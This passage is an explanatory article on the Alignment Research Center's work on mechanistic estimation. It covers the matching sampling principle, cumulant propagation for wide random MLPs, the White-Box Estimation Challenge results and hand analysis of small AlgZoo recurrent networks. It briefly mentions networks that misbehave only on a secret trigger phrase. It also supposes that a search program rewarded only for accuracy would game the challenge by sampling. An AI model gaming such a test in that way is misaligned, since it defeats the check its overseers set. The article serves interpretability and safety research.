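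ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which is a serious gap in a proposed formal standard. An estimator may run the network on particular inputs, as in the circuit with 1,024 cases, as long as it doesn't generalize from them without a reason. Hilton said that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms, with very few borderline cases left, but that the idea isn't yet precise enough for outsiders to check. An algorithm's accuracy and running time are easy to measure, but ARC still has to judge whether it is mechanistic. Nobody can prove or refute the general principle while one of its three conditions is informal.

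### Explanations that just state the answer

A more obvious flaw in Neyman's first version is that the explanation π could be a single number, the network's average output, which the estimator could return.

The repair is to ask many questions about the same network. Neyman gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The estimator has to work out the average output for a given c, when only the other input, x, varies at random. For example, c could be the first half of a text and x the second half. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c. The accuracy requirement becomes

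E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

where E_c is an average over random contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the mean and variance over x. If c has 40 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion contexts. An explanation as long as a network with a million weights has room for about a million answers, or one for every million contexts, so listing them is no use. It has to contain something that applies across contexts. The repair therefore depends on having far more contexts than the explanation could list.

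The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. Neyman explains that requiring accuracy in every context would be too strict, because c could itself be a complicated program, and π can't describe a program that nobody has chosen yet. But an estimator can pass this test and still fail badly in some contexts. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average variance is 0.25 and ε is 0.01. An estimator that is exactly right in almost every context could still pass if it answered 0 where the truth is 1 in one context out of 40,000. Someone worried about catastrophes would ask about a few carefully chosen contexts, and the estimator might be wrong in those.

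### Training and explaining together

The corrected principle states only that a good explanation exists. Neyman's "train and explain" version adds that it can be found efficiently. For every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant times as long. Given the same random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, T produces the trained network T(s) and E produces its explanation E(s). The estimator's error must match that of sampling on average over both contexts and seeds, so an individual training run could still have a poor explanation.

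In practice, E would be the algorithm that records structure as training adds it. According to Winer's June 2026 account for ARC, the remaining steps are to convert that structure into advice for an estimator and use the estimator to calculate quantities relevant to safety.

If explaining takes as long as training, a developer has to pay for twice as much computation. Neyman calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small price for avoiding catastrophe. But the formal statement allows any constant factor, so an explaining algorithm that took fifty times as long as training would also satisfy it. Few developers would pay for that much computation.

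This is also the riskier half of ARC's bet. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that good explanations very likely exist for all computational phenomena. But he puts the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks at "less than 50-50".

### Other versions

Neyman also states the principle for computer programs. Here θ is any program, stopped after a million steps if it hasn't finished, and a single estimator has to work for all of them. Programs can implement any neural network, so such an estimator would cover every architecture.

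A bolder variant treats the program itself as the random context and provides no explanation. The estimator must then find any structure on its own and, given enough time, converge on the right answer for every program. This should be manageable for most random programs, since they have little interesting structure. Networks with random weights are a similar but easier case, and ARC chose to start with them because they contain almost nothing to explain.

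Another version, without ε, gives the estimator only as much time as a single run and requires its squared error to be no larger than the variance of a single output. We can recover the original principle by treating m runs of a network as one run of a bigger network that outputs their average. The bigger network takes m times as long and has 1/m of the variance, so matching a single run of it means matching m samples of the original. This doesn't quite prove the two versions equivalent, because the estimator for the bigger network might have to be different for each m.

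The same trick suggests that a mechanistic estimator could also match more sophisticated sampling methods, including the importance sampling that won in 2024. An importance sampler is a program that takes random choices as input and whose average output is the quantity being estimated. If the principle holds for that program, a mechanistic estimator can estimate the average at least as accurately as the sampler in about the same time. Hilton said that the strongest forms of the conjecture require beating every sampling method. Christiano went further in 2026, conjecturing that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem as computation increases.

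### What the new test gives up

The main benefit to ARC is that it can now tell whether a method is good enough. Neyman writes that it previously had no particular benchmark for its estimates. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) credits the change of goal with leading to details of its algorithm that nobody would otherwise have looked for. The numerical target also allowed ARC to launch a public competition with the contest platform AIcrowd, in which entrants try to improve ARC's estimates for random networks.

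But matching sampling is a weak requirement for the rare events that motivated the work. If an event has a very small probability p, its variance is also about p, so sampling with n runs has an expected squared error of about p/n. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/n whenever p is below 1/n. It therefore meets the requirement for any event too rare for sampling to find. With 65,536 runs, an estimator can give the same answer for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe and an impossible one. More runs rule out that answer only when there are enough for sampling to find the event as well.

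ARC knows that matching sampling isn't enough. It hopes that a mechanistic estimator that always matches sampling would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure. The example of the three conditions shows how that could happen, but the principle doesn't imply that it will, and the algorithms don't exist yet.

The test is also a weaker measure of whether an explanation is complete. Surprise accounting has a stopping point, set by the amount of optimization behind the network, but an estimator can match sampling while leaving a lot of structure unexplained, as long as the resulting error is smaller than the sampler's.

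How much an explanation can leave out depends on the behaviour. Hilton's circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 input settings, so its variance is zero and a sampler gets the exact answer from a single run. A mechanistic estimator must therefore be exact too. Knowing only that the final gate is an OR gives an estimate of 75%, which fails, while the full 23-bit explanation passes. If the output varies a lot between inputs, sampling is much less accurate, and a rough explanation may be enough.

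Human understanding plays no part in the test, as ARC intended. Formally, an explanation is just a string of bits, and Hilton granted that "explanation" may be a poor word for it. In the algorithms ARC has developed so far, an explanation might be something like the singular value decomposition of a matrix.

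## Do estimates read from the weights beat sampling on random networks?

ARC chose to start with networks that have random weights, which have so little structure that an estimator needs no explanation besides the weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed that an estimator can do better than sampling on such networks without running them on any input, if they are wide enough for their depth.

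The networks are MLPs of width n, so the input, the output and each hidden layer have n numbers. Each of the L hidden layers multiplies by an n × n matrix and applies ReLU, and one more matrix produces the output. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The task is to estimate the average value of each output over standard normal inputs.

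Most theory about wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, which doesn't help estimate a particular network's average output over inputs. Weights in the last matrix are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average over all such networks is zero, but the average for a particular network generally isn't.

One run of the network takes about n² steps per layer. The outputs have a variance of about 1, so a sampler needs 1/ε² runs to reach an expected squared error of ε², or about n²/ε² steps per layer.

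### Passing a distribution through the network

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which passes means, covariances and higher-order correlations through the network. K is the highest order it tracks. With K = 2, it works as follows:

1. Start with the input, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. At a weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the table of covariances Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
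3. At a ReLU layer, pretend that the incoming numbers follow a joint bell curve with these means and covariances. Calculate the mean and variance of each neuron's output exactly for that bell curve. For two different neurons i and j, multiply their incoming covariance by c_i × c_j, where c_i is the probability that neuron i is active.
4. Continue to the last matrix and return the means.

The bell curve in step 3 is a good approximation in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. The shortcut for covariances also works because the neurons are only weakly related. Suppose two neurons receive standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.1. Each is active half the time, so the shortcut gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, while the true covariance of their outputs is 0.0258. The shortcut becomes more accurate as the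 network gets wider, because the typical correlation between two neurons shrinks like 1/√n.

But a neuron always has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the shortcut would give a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.341, and widening the network wouldn't reduce the error. Step 3 therefore calculates variances separately. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to higher orders by treating every cumulant in which the same neuron appears more than once as a special case, using quantities they call power cumulants.

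They also track one extra number when K is odd, which for K = 1 is the average variance of the neurons in a layer. An algorithm that tracked only means couldn't correctly estimate the average output of a ReLU, because that depends on how spread out the input is. For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is about 0.399σ. With both refinements removed, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

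A third improvement saves computation. The third-order cumulants of a layer of width n fill an n × n × n table, which has 16.8 million entries at width 256. The team found a way to write this table using only about n² numbers and keep it in that form from layer to layer. This "factorized" version gives the same answer as the basic one but takes about n times fewer steps when n is large.

The general approach is older than ARC's paper. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron in 1999, and other researchers had passed covariances through whole networks before ARC did. ARC's 2022 version of cumulant propagation handled only additions and multiplications. The new paper extends the method to any order in networks with ReLUs and works out how large the error is.

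### What the theorem guarantees

With K orders tracked, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^K. To reach a target of ε², the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is no larger than ε². The basic version takes about n^(K+1) steps and the factorized version about n^K, if K is at least 3. In terms of the target, this gives:

| Method | Time to reach a squared error of about ε² |
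|---|---|
| Random sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² |
| Factorized cumulant propagation | n/ε² |

For example, let n be 1,000 and the target ε² be one billionth. Sampling needs a billion runs of about a million steps each, or 10^15 steps per layer. The factorized version can use K = 3 and needs about 10^9 steps, ignoring constant factors. A slightly stricter target would require K = 4 and about 10^12 steps, still 1,000 times fewer than sampling. The theorem guarantees only this smaller saving, a factor of n, because it has to hold for every target.

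The theorem guarantees the factor of n only if ε² is at most about 1/n², so the estimate must be at least as accurate as one from n² samples. For looser targets, it guarantees only that the algorithm matches sampling. The target also can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n, since K would then grow without limit. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, though the team believes more work would extend it.

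The most restrictive condition is that the depth stays fixed while the width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the depth and n is the width, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth multiplies this bound by 8 when K is 3, while sampling doesn't get less accurate with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on random MLPs whose depth grows along with their width, or on a network of fixed width as the target error approaches zero.

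### The experiments

The team tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, with K from 1 to 4. To measure the errors, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs and treated the averages as the true values.

At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the FLOPs. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. They also did badly on narrow networks, where tracking more orders could make the estimate worse.

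These comparisons count FLOPs, not running time. According to the Alignment Research Center, the algorithms often take longer than sampling to reach the same error, because nobody has seriously optimized the code. Most of the time goes into a small share of the FLOPs that the program handles inefficiently. The FLOP counts also leave out redundant work that the program does but a better one could avoid. Turning the theoretical savings into faster estimates would therefore require much better software.

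The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Here the team estimated how often a neuron in the fourth layer receives an input above 3. They compared the factorized algorithm, with K = 3, to sampling with a similar number of FLOPs, enough for 5,695 runs. The algorithm's error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times below 1 in 5,695. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1 in 5,695. The matching sampling principle doesn't require accuracy on events this rare.

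Still, this is a favourable kind of rare event. The neuron's inputs nearly follow a bell curve, and the event is one of them landing far out in the tail. Assuming an exact bell curve made the estimates worse, and most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, which the algorithm is designed to track. A network that misbehaves only on a secret phrase would be a very different problem, and random weights almost never contain such a trigger.

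The team also used the estimates to train a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, a process called distillation. At each of 256 steps, one version adjusted the small network using the algorithm's estimate of the average mismatch between the two networks, and the other used the mismatch on 36 random inputs, which takes a comparable number of FLOPs. Both versions worked, but training on random inputs was slightly more efficient. One likely reason is that the errors from random inputs differ at each step and partly cancel over time, while the algorithm's errors are systematic. Another is that the small network's weights stop being random once training starts, and the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights.

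### Intersections of half-spaces

Cumulant propagation is a deduction-projection estimator, ARC's term for an estimator that divides a long calculation into steps. After each exact step (deduction), it simplifies the result (projection) to keep the description small enough to handle. The simplification introduces error, so the main problem is deciding what to keep.

The first problem of this kind that ARC solved was to find the probability that a random point lies in all of k randomly chosen half-spaces. The half-space of a list of numbers v contains every point x for which the dot product v·x is zero or more, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a single random ReLU layer are active at once.

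The exact answer is the average of the product h₁(x) × h₂(x) × … × h_k(x), where h_t(x) is 1 if x lies in the t-th half-space and 0 if it doesn't. ARC's estimator starts with the constant 1 and multiplies in one factor at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial, measured by average squared difference. It returns the average of the final polynomial.

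With two half-spaces, we can do this by hand. Let x be standard normal, let v₁ and v₂ have length 1, and let their dot product be 0.5. The closest polynomial of degree 1 to h₁(x) is 0.5 + 0.399(v₁·x). Multiplying this by h₂(x) and taking the average gives

0.25 + 0.159 × (v₁·v₂) = 0.25 + 0.159 × 0.5 ≈ 0.330

The true probability is 1/3, while assuming the two events were independent would give 1/4. A polynomial of degree 1 captures most of the dependence between the half-spaces, and a higher degree would capture more.

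The estimator keeps the low-degree part because that part matters most for the later factors. High-degree patterns are so numerous that a later, random half-space is unlikely to correlate much with any one of them. To match sampling, the degree d has to be the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². Finding the polynomials quickly enough was the hard part.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this approach to other problems in which the answer is the average of a product of random factors. One is counting the solutions of a random logic puzzle with three variables per clause (random #3-SAT). On this problem, as with half-spaces, the estimators roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They do worse relative to sampling on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

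ARC once hoped that mechanistic estimators could always do strictly better than sampling, if only by a logarithmic factor. Beating sampling could then have stood in for "mechanistic", which has no formal definition, because a computer can check it. On 4 December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) reported that such improvements exist for several problems, including random logic puzzles, but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and ARC verified it in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires mechanistic estimators only to do as well as sampling, but it makes a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic" less likely. The substitute would have been imperfect even without the counterexample, since carefully spaced sample points (quasi-Monte Carlo)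 often beat random ones in the same way and aren't mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues write that the project took about a person-year and was a strategic mistake, largely because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving the problem.

### An open contest

ARC's own experiments compare its algorithms mainly with plain sampling. A better test is to let other people compete using any method. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, invited contestants to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of FLOPs. The contest allowed sampling, but its organizers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

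The warm-up round used networks 256 wide and 8 layers deep. Phase 1, which opened in June, kept the same width but used 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. The budget of 2.72 × 10^11 FLOPs per network was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. An entry's score was its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with any share below 10% counting as 10%. Lower scores were better.

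In this phase, methods based on variations of sampling tended to do best, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One example, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs. These inputs are all the same distance from the origin, and their directions are so evenly spread that any polynomial of degree 5 or less has exactly the right average over them. On the 50 public test networks, the entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Part of the gain came from a faster way of multiplying matrices, which reduced the computation needed without changing the estimates.

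The entry uses the weights only to run the network. It doesn't tailor its inputs to the network, and it would work the same way if nobody understood how activations pass from layer to layer.

Contestants also tried to improve on ARC's approach. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an estimator that passes means, covariances and some third-order information through all 32 layers, with corrections learned from about half a million random networks. Its squared error was about four times that of quasi-Monte Carlo with the same number of FLOPs. Pepper answers "no, not yet" to the contest's question of whether anyone could predict activations from the weights more accurately than by running the network many times.

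The more useful part of that entry is its diagnosis of the estimator's errors. Tracking the third-order cumulants in full would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire budget, and the substitute that fit the budget matched the true values in the deep layers with an R² of 0.50 instead of 0.93. When Pepper fed the true means and covariances into the estimator at every layer, it beat quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7. The formulas for a single layer are therefore good enough, but errors build up over many layers.

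*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of published entries written with help from a language model, describes an estimator by Team Puffi that includes fourth-order information using a technique borrowed from cosmology. It had about half the error of ARC's fourth-order algorithm and used roughly 1/200 of the compute. On the same networks, its error was still about eight times that of an estimate from a fixed set of inputs like skye_nygaard's. Team Puffi did better by using a cumulant calculation for roughly the first nine layers to correct an estimate from fixed inputs, which reduced the final error by 17.6%.

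These results count against the expectation that the best algorithms would avoid sampling. The best possible algorithms may still do so, but dozens of contestants, many with heavy help from language models, didn't find such an algorithm for these networks in about two months. The results don't contradict ARC's theorem, which concerns networks much wider than they are deep, and ARC had said before the contest that its methods break down as depth grows.

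The organizers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, this should reduce the squared error of its third-order algorithm by a factor of about 500. The budget rose to 2.2 × 10^12 FLOPs, again enough for about 65,000 runs of a network. But by ARC's FLOP counts, the factorized third-order algorithm would need about four times this budget, so contestants still had to find a method that used less compute.

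Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, with the winners due to be announced on 15 November. A win for cumulants would confirm that reading the weights beats sampling in wide, fairly shallow networks, but it wouldn't reverse the outcome at 256 by 32, because Phase 2 used different dimensions.

### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the higher-order correlations it ignores are small. In a wide random network, an unusual pattern involving seven neurons at once has almost no effect on the output. Training can change this. If responding to the product of seven signals helps the network, training may strengthen that pattern, even though every smaller group of the signals looks unrelated. An algorithm that stops at third-order or fourth-order cumulants would then miss the pattern that the output mainly depends on. Tracking every group of seven neurons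 would take far too much computation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a planned algorithm that records structure during training and produces advice on which higher-order patterns the estimator should track. One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured random distribution, from which the trained weights would look like a typical draw. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a model might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. The useful structure would then be in the scrambled result instead of in the weights.

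ARC's most concrete progress beyond random networks concerns an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, the second is trained, and the network applies a final activation function to the second layer's sum. In November 2025, ARC described a partial solution meant to work for any choice of second-layer weights.

The approach treats the final sum as a polynomial in the inputs and writes it in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of building blocks that are uncorrelated when the inputs are standard normal. Suppose there is a single input x and the sum is

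f(x) = 2 + 3x + 0.5(x² − 1)

The mean of f is its constant term, 2. Its variance is 3² + 2 × 0.5² = 9.5. But the final activation function isn't linear, so the average output depends on the whole distribution of f, including its higher cumulants. The third cumulant is 28. Of this, 27 comes from combining the coefficient 3, used twice, with the coefficient 0.5, and 1 comes from using 0.5 three times. With many inputs, the coefficients of each degree fill a large table, and each cumulant is a sum over all the ways of linking copies of these tables.

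That leaves two problems. The first is how to obtain the coefficients, which ARC proposes to supply as the explanation. They fit within the permitted length as long as the number of samples to be matched is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC also believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside training.

The second problem is to add up the infinitely many combinations. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. If it is large but not enormous, ARC needs a quick way to recognize which combinations are too small to matter, and in November 2025 it had only a partial method. Even a complete algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice, because it is likely to be quite complex.

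## How large a trained network can be explained to these standards?

ARC has no general method for explaining trained networks yet, but its researchers can try to explain individual networks by hand. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a set of recurrent networks and transformers that perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest that ARC studied in depth has 432 weights, and ARC failed to fully explain it.

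### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 9, 4, 1, the right answer is the third position. The network reads one number at a time and keeps a hidden state, which is a list of d activations that it updates at every step. For n numbers, x_0 to x_{n−1}, the whole calculation is

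- h_0 = 0
- h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh · h_t + W_hi · x_t), for t from 0 to n − 1
- logits = W_oh · h_n

The d weights in W_hi feed in the new number, the d × d matrix W_hh carries over the previous state, and the n × d matrix W_oh turns the final state into one logit for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit. The network has d + d² + nd weights in total, or 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the behaviour to explain is the network's accuracy on them.

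### Ten weights

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, and the 10-weight network misidentifies it about once in 13,000 tries. Let Δ be the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. The network is right when x_0 is larger and Δ is positive, or when x_1 is larger and Δ is negative.

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the output. ARC uses this to rescale the two neurons, A and B, so that A receives each new number with weight +1 and B with weight −1. W_hh then has the rows (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1.

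Suppose x_0 is positive. After the first step, A holds x_0 and B holds 0. After the second, A is ReLU(x_1 − p·x_0) and B is ReLU(r·x_0 − x_1). In the output, A lowers Δ and B raises it, so there are three cases:

- If x_1 is below p·x_0, only B is active and Δ is positive. This is right, because x_1 is the smaller number.
- If x_1 is above r·x_0, only A is active and Δ is negative. This is right too, because x_1 is the larger number.
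- In between, both are active and Δ = a_0·x_0 − a_1·x_1, where a_0 and a_1 are positive. The two numbers can be equal here, so Δ changes sign in exactly the right place only if a_0 = a_1.

Negative values of x_0 give three more cases, with q and s in place of p and r. On a graph of x_1 against x_0, the six cases are wedges that meet at the origin. The network is always right in four of them. In the other two, a_0 and a_1 differ by at most about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11).

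In those two wedges, the network switches its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, so the line is about 1/4,096 radians from the correct one. The network errs in the two slivers between these lines, which cover about 1/2,048 radians in total. A standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the chance of landing in a sliver is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

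Under surprise accounting, ARC's score for explanations, almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. The explanation itself adds about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each entry of W_hh is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a_0 and a_1 is larger in each of the four easy wedges | 4 |
| That a_0 and a_1 agree to 1 part in 2^11 in the other two wedges | 22 |

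The 4 bits in the middle row look redundant. In the first case above, for example, a_0 divided by a_1 is r, which ARC had already compared with 1. The other three easy wedges work the same way, so the total could be about 36. This hardly matters, because ARC's match with the bits of optimization is only approximate. The match depends on the assumption that training had to make a_0 and a_1 nearly equal.

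The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand. If p, q, r and s are all 1 and every output weight is +1 or −1, Δ equals 2(x_0 − x_1) everywhere, so it always has the right sign.

### Thirty-two weights

The network for three numbers has four neurons and is 98.5% accurate. It is already deep enough that ARC wouldn't accept checking every region as an adequate explanation. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduce both the computation and the number of bits.

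Symmetry can reduce the number of cases to check. In the two-neuron network, if p equalled s, q equalled r and the output weights were all the same size, then changing the sign of both inputs would make the two neurons trade places and reverse Δ. The right answer would switch as well, so checking three wedges would cover all six. In a trained network, a symmetry like this is only approximate, and an estimate that relies on it loses some accuracy.

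ARC produced two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Together they roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC also thinks it has more or less reached a full understanding by the standard of surprise accounting, but is less sure of this than for the smaller network. The analysis again led to a better network built by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

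An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy copies. An estimator that always returned 98.5% would fail this test once the noise changed the accuracy. But the copies all come from one network, so the test can't show whether a method designed by hand for that network would work on a network trained from another random seed. ARC considers averaging over seeds a better but more demanding test.

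### 432 weights

The network for ten numbers has sixteen neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. Going through its regions one by one is no longer feasible, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable job. After rescaling, it found five that receive strong signals only from one another and from the input. If we round their weights to whole numbers and write n2 for the activation of neuron 2, the updates are

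- n2 becomes ReLU(n2 + n4)
- n4 becomes ReLU(x − n2 − n4)
- n6 becomes ReLU(n2 − x)
- n7 becomes ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)
- n1 becomes ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

where x is the new number and the values in brackets come from the previous step.

The argument uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Let S be n2 + n4 before an update. After the update, n2 is S and n4 is max(x, S) − S, so their sum is max(x, S). Since the sum starts at zero, it is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds this running maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the increase since then.

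Neuron 7 becomes max(S, x) − x, the running maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 does the same subtraction with the older maximum in neuron 2, so its maximum leaves out the number just before the newest. In neuron 1's update, n6 − n7 is the difference between the maximum without one number and the full maximum. Adding n2 + n4 cancels the full maximum, and the result is the maximum without the number two places before the newest.

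These are the activations for the list 3, 9, 4, 1:

| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 9 − 1 = 8. Neuron 1 leaves out the 9, so it is 4 − 1 = 3. The difference of 5 shows that the omitted number is the largest and that the second-largest is 5 lower.

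ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. It extended the pattern to build a 22-neuron network that computes all ten and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. This proves that a recurrent network can solve the task well this way. But the 22-neuron network has 726 weights, and ARC can't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in it.

Most of the eleven neurons that ARC hasn't explained are densely connected, so no small group of them can be studied alone. ARC also makes approximations, such as treating a weight near 1 as exactly 1, and hasn't worked out how much they matter. The resulting errors grow as the neurons get more complex.

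The analysis is incomplete by ARC's test because it doesn't adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy. It gives a reason to expect a decent score, but no way to calculate 95.3% rather than 80% or 99%. Before any analysis, someone could estimate 10%, because there are ten positions to choose from. That estimate is mechanistic, but its squared error is about sixteen times the average squared error of an estimate from a single random run.

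ARC therefore poses the challenge of designing a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network with the same amount of computation. Entrants can measure their errors on noisy copies of it, and ARC says a good method should also work on five other networks of the same shape. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs, or 2.9 million multiplications, would typically give the network's accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. An ordinary laptop can do that in well under a second, but ARC would consider a mechanistic estimate that good "a major research breakthrough".

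### Attempts from outside ARC

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments under ARC's post. One of them studied the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous state. For each neuron, the signal is close to

a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is here the second-largest, and δ is how many steps ago the largest appeared. The formula fits the activations with an R² of 0.992, though closer to 0.95 for some subsets. The reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce this pattern. It was also still unclear to the reader how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position, which is what it has to output.

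The other, Martin Keane, tried to describe the whole network. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network processes the list, so its angle indicates how long ago a number arrived, and the output weights convert this angle into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from lists in which the second-largest does. It lowers the logit for the position of the largest number and raises the one for the second-largest. Disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so an explanation could ignore few parts of the network.

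Keane also found that the network is right 100% of the time when every input except the largest two is set to zero. Zeroing the other eight inputs makes the mechanism much easier to see, but it also removes the errors, whose rate ARC wants to estimate. The network gets 4.7% of ordinary lists wrong, and those errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers. Someone who understood only the two-number case would estimate an accuracy of 100%, which is about as close to the true figure as the estimate from running the network on 20 random lists.

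The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied by asking whether Keane could turn the account into a mechanistic estimate, and noted that this would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Michael Winer, writing for ARC in June 2026, explains that the ban on generalizing from samples covers a network's parts as well as its output. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator still may not assume that they are correlated in general. The formula with the R² of 0.992 has the same problem, because the reader fitted it to the activations. It might not hold if the weights changed, and checking would require running the network again.

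Keane then tried something closer to the method that worked for ten weights. If we know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear and the steps combine into a single matrix. The pattern of active neurons was quite stable after a large number arrived, but each of the 90 combinations of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers needs its own matrix. Keane found that two or three directions account for most of the variation in the logits, but wasn't sure the work followed ARC's brief. Keane didn't estimate the accuracy in this work.

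As of early December 2026, no person or AI system appears to have published a solution. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described the models as uninterpreted. The talk presented estimates that match sampling as a practical intermediate target on the way to complete understanding, and one that "can be surprisingly difficult to achieve". In late October, SLMath's *Upcoming Scientific Events* listed a winter school, co-organized by Hilton, on "existing mechanistic estimators for random structures" and on conjectures about estimators in general. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

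The lack of a solution to the AlgZoo challenge is only modest evidence that it is difficult, because it isn't clear how many people have seriously tried or whether anyone has tried the strongest AI systems on it. The challenge also suits automated search less well than the mathematical question that an OpenAI model settled for ARC. A program rewarded only for accuracy would probably find a clever way to sample, and no formal definition of "mechanistic" would rule that out.

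### Weak explanations or a strict test?

Part of the difficulty comes from ARC's test. Many interpretability researchers would be pleased with an account like Keane's, which describes how the network stores positions and how it tells the largest number from the second-largest, but ARC also requires the estimate to account for the network's mistakes. The gap between an idealized mechanism and the real weights was a problem for compact proofs too, and a heuristic estimate still has to predict the gap's typical effect.

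The test is also hard to pass for tiny networks, because running them takes so little computation. The cubic proof about the max-of-K transformer takes about as much computation as four runs, but if its bound is used as an estimate of the accuracy, the squared error is about ten times what would be expected from four random runs. One of the better results under the first standard would therefore fail the second, although a lower bound is not meant to be a best guess.

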